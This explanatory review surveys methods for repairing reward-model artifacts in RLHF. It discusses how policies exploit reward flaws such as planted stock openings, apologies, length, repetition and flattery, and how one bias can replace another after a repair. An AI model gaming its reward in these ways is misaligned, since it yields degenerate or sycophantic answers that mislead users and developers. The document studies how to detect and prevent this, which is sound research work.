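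Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and policies about once a week with new human comparisons. In a test with equal amounts of preference data, crowd workers preferred the policy whose data included answers from more recent models. The test does not show which errors the new labels corrected. The main drawback is the need for continual labelling. Ziegler and colleagues found that collecting labels during training also complicated their software and quality control, and recommended collecting them in batches.

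*RRM*, the paper that planted a stock opening in preferred answers, pairs prompts with answers written for other prompts, which requires no new human labels. An answer written for the prompt should beat one written for another prompt, and two answers written for other prompts should tie, even if one is longer or better formatted.

The ties weaken an artifact. Suppose that in 100 labelled pairs, only the preferred answer has the stock opening. With no contrary examples, the fitted bonus for the opening is infinite. Attaching the same 100 pairs to an unrelated prompt and labelling them as ties is like adding 50 wins and 50 losses, which lowers the bonus to ln(150/50), or 1.10. Ten such sets lower it to ln(600/500), or 0.18, but not to zero.

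In best-of-n sampling, the reward model trained this way chose answers with the planted opening less often than an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy on RewardBench was 84.2%, compared with 80.6% for the ordinary model. A policy trained on its preferences won 52.5% of comparisons on a benchmark that corrects for length, compared with 33.5% for one trained on the ordinary model's preferences. The developer doesn't have to know what the artifact is, but the method works only for artifacts unrelated to the prompt.

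If developers know the flaw, targeted examples such as the near-empty answers that Zhao and colleagues labelled as wrong can be enough to fix it. Developers can look for unknown flaws with adversarial training, in which they search for bad answers that the reward model scores highly and add them to the training data as rejected answers.

### Keeping the policy close to the labelled text

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tried to keep the policy away from text that the reward model had not learned to score, without changing the labels. Their reward model outputs the usual score and a prediction of the next token in its training data. A token that the policy writes counts as unsupported if this prediction gives it a probability below one in 10,000.

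PPO normally trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward that an unfinished answer will eventually earn. Dai and colleagues train the critic to predict −15, a value meant to be lower than any ordinary prediction, after an unsupported token. The policy learns to avoid such tokens. Unlike a KL penalty, this method deducts nothing for supported tokens.

One experiment compared a proxy reward model's judgements with a gold model's during ordinary PPO to check that unsupported tokens signal unreliable scores. The two models agreed on 76% of comparisons when the policy's answers were fully supported and on 58% when they were not. The gap was about 9 percentage points in one repeat run and about 16 in another.

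They then trained a seven-billion-parameter policy against proxies of three sizes. The gold score kept rising with the new method, while most of the alternatives, including a KL penalty and ensembles of four reward models, eventually overoptimised. In a separate test, they trained a reward model on an existing preference dataset and used GPT-4o to judge the policies. The table shows how often each policy beat the starting model.

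| Training method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score in an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| Behaviour-supported | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The method adds little overhead because one network provides both the score and the support check. But it addresses coverage gaps, not annotation artifacts, because an overvalued word appears in the labelled data and so will usually count as supported wherever it fits the context. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a well-trained reward model.

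Loops could also pass the check, because repeating a phrase makes it more probable, so later copies may count as supported even if the first did not. Dai and colleagues found that answers from ordinary PPO and one of the ensembles approached the maximum length. Their own method produced shorter answers, but length alone does not show whether the long answers were repetitive.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives less weight to fragile judgements. In methods like GRPO, an answer becomes more probable if it scores above its group's average and less probable if it scores below. The paper calculates how much the weights in the reward model's final layer would have to change to reverse that decision:

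$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar{h}\|}$$

A<sub>j</sub> is the answer's score minus the group average, h<sub>j</sub> is the reward model's internal vector for the answer, and h̄ is the group's average vector. Training multiplies the answer's influence by 1 − ε/Δ<sub>j</sub>, where ε is the size of error to guard against. Suppose two answers both score 0.5 above average, but their vectors lie 1 and 5 units from the group's average. Dividing 0.5 by each distance gives Δ values of 0.5 and 0.1, so with ε = 0.05 the first answer keeps 90% of its influence and the second keeps 50%.

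The method needs only one reward model and no access to its training data. In most settings, policies trained with it had higher win rates under a gold model than policies trained with the alternatives, including the method from Dai and colleagues. It is less suited to an artifact that the reward model has learned confidently, because a large bonus for the artifact can make a wrong decision look robust.

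### The reward model that favoured apologies

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, describe a case that resembles the constant apologies of early chatbots. A reward model learned from preference data to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy then kept apologising because this earned high scores, and its training collapsed.

The case would be a direct example of a learned preference leading to repeated text, but the paper presents it only as an illustration with a short caption. The paper doesn't report how many apologies appeared in the preferred and rejected answers, so the pattern could have come from the labels or from the reward model's own generalisation. It also reports no test in which correcting the labels stopped the apologies.

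The paper's proposed repair is to update the reward model throughout training, using the policy's internal state. An added module lets the reward model use the policy's final-layer vectors for each answer. After each round, the method pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and trains the added module and the scoring layer on these preference pairs. It also trains the reward model to spread out its scores for answers to the same prompt. The rest of the reward model stays frozen, which keeps the added computation low.

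The policy's internal state seems to contain information that distinguishes normal answers from ones that exploit the reward. Huang and colleagues sorted answers into these two groups by hand. The average similarity between internal vectors was 0.75 among normal answers and 0.67 among exploitative ones, but only 0.45 between the two groups.

With Llama-3-8B, the method raised the length-controlled win rate from 28.4% to 34.5% and shortened answers by about 8%. Updating only the scoring layer gave 31.0%. Replacing the policy's vectors with random noise gave 25.4%, worse than leaving the reward model unchanged. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%.

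These are good results, but the method has a weakness as a remedy for artifacts, because the reward model's own scores, rather than human labels, decide which answer wins in each new pair. If an apology wrongly earns the highest score, the update can strengthen that mistake. The policy's vectors might counteract this, but Huang and colleagues did not test the method on a known artifact.

### Dividing the score into factors

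The Bayesian non-negative reward model from Duan and colleagues changes how the score is built. It has 1,024 factors, and an answer's score is

$$r = \sum_k \theta_k \Phi_k$$

where θ<sub>k</sub> is how strongly the answer activates factor k, and Φ<sub>k</sub> is that factor's weight across all answers. Neither can be negative. The model learns a probability distribution for each quantity, and training favours small values so that only a few factors should matter for any one answer. The hope is that the model will drop superficial features. But an artifact does help to predict the labels it came from, so a preference for fewer factors does not by itself give the model a reason to drop it.

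The test that most closely resembled an annotation artifact used pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 with an ordinary reward model to 0.12 with the new one, but the new model was only slightly better at identifying the better answer. The ordinary model was right on only 33.6% of these pairs, and a reported gain of 2.7 points would still leave the new model wrong on more than 60%.

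Restructuring the model added little training time, increasing it from 11.70 to 11.86 hours for an eight-billion-parameter model. The benefit to policies is less clear. The paper reports average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over two starting models on eight benchmarks, but averaging the individual scores in the same table gives gains of about 7.5 and 0.2. Most of the larger gain comes from one trivia test. Two human experts also compared 50 pairs of answers, and on average preferred the trained policy's answer in 51% of pairs and the starting model's in 31%. Comparing a policy with its starting model does not isolate the effect of the new reward model, because training against an ordinary one might also have helped.

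Dividing the score into factors makes it easier to inspect. Duan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to describe what activated some of them. One factor responded to the answer "Sorry, but I can't assist with that" to a question about blowing up a balloon. Its activation was 0.97 and its weight 0.0302, so it added about 0.03 points to an answer labelled as worse in the test data. No factor can subtract points, so the model can rank this refusal below a helpful answer only if other factors give the helpful answer more points.

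GPT-5 also described some factors as responding to chaotic text or to answers that repeated the prompt. The reward model can evidently represent some kinds of degenerate text, but these factors cannot lower a score either. The descriptions do not show how often a policy trained against the model would produce such text.

### When one bias replaces another

The main objection to all these repairs is that a policy optimises whatever reward remains. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where removing one bias leads the policy to exploit another feature correlated with it. In their length-penalty experiment, the strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%.

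A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose length and confidence are normally distributed in the reference model's answers, both measured in standard deviations, and the reward includes 0.2 points for each unit of length. Under the best policy with a KL penalty, removing the length bonus changes average confidence by

$$-\frac{0.2 \times \rho}{\beta}$$

where ρ is the correlation between length and confidence in the reference model's answers. If shorter answers tend to sound more confident, with ρ = −0.3, then at β = 0.1 average confidence rises by 0.6 standard deviations. If ρ is zero, confidence does not change. The reward model and the repair are identical in both cases.

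Lamparth and colleagues classify the possible outcomes by what happens to true quality and to unwanted features other than the one the developer meant to fix:

| True quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution |

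Tests on a fixed set of answers cannot tell success from substitution or overcorrection. The proof varies only the reference model and keeps the test answers, reward model, repair, true quality scores and β the same. Four reference models give four different outcomes: success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection. Any score calculated from the fixed answers is the same in all four cases, even if the developer knows the true quality of every test answer.

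The proof shows that substitution can go unnoticed, but it doesn't show that this is common. Testing on the reference model's own answers would reveal some of the correlations that matter, but standard benchmarks usually contain answers from other models.

Ranking accuracy also doesn't detect changes in the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as halving β, which can be enough to make a rare token the usual output. A repair that also enlarged the scores could therefore worsen the output without changing the reward model's accuracy.

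Lamparth and colleagues found signs of the problem in a published method that estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts the trend. With answers to all prompts pooled, the method reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, all four of the strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them the new bias was larger than the old one. The pooled figure did not show this new bias, which matters more because a policy learns from differences between answers to the same prompt.

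Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. In five, the policy's true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the fall appeared only when they retested the methods. Another twelve reported better policies but did not report changes in a stated list of other unwanted features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the effect on the policy's true quality. None of the 30 therefore had enough evidence to establish that its method worked without a side effect. This does not mean the methods failed, and a developer might reasonably accept a small side effect in return for a better policy.

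The evidence that substitution occurs in practice is still limited. The main experiment used one policy model and a fixed length penalty rather than one matched to the reward model's measured bias, so a gentler correction might do less harm. Lamparth and colleagues also found that when eight language models endorsed a person who was at fault, their answers were about 125 characters shorter than their other answers. They found no significant change in flattery in their training experiment, although this difference in length suggests that a length penalty could encourage it.

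Pang and colleagues had similarly suspected that blocking one overused token would bring out another. This could happen even if the two tokens were uncorrelated. Suppose a policy uses "conduct" at a certain place in 90% of its translations, "in accordance with" in 9%, and other wording in 1%. If a repair removes "conduct" and the other phrases keep their relative probabilities, "in accordance with" rises to 90%. Lamparth and colleagues provide evidence that a policy can shift from one broad habit to another, but nobody appears to have tested whether the same happens with individual tokens by repairing one token's score and training again.

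### How to test a repair

To answer the objection, developers need to examine a policy's output after the repair. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using best-of-n or a short training run with the repaired reward model, starting from at least two reference models of different origins. Developers should measure true quality, track at least length, confidence, flattery and any change in the scale of the scores, and compare the results with a matching run that uses the unrepaired reward model. Lamparth and colleagues prove that measuring quality and every relevant unwanted feature in both policies is enough to distinguish the outcomes.

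For degenerate text, the list should also include repetition and coherence, which the main results of the studies by Dai, Huang, Duan, Lamparth and their colleagues don't measure directly. Developers could count repeated three-token sequences, as Pang and colleagues did, and ask people whether the answers make sense. They should also compare the frequency of every word and short phrase before and after the repair, because counting only the word they targeted would miss any word that became overused in its place. Similarly, counting only mentions of goblins after OpenAI removed the reward that favoured them would miss any replacement.

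Average repetition can stay low even when a few answers loop badly. If 1% of answers change from no repetition to almost complete repetition, the average share of repeated sequences rises by only about one percentage point. The developer should therefore also report how many answers exceed a high level of repetition. Even a thorough test covers only the features on its list, and the policy may have shifted to a pattern that isn't on it.
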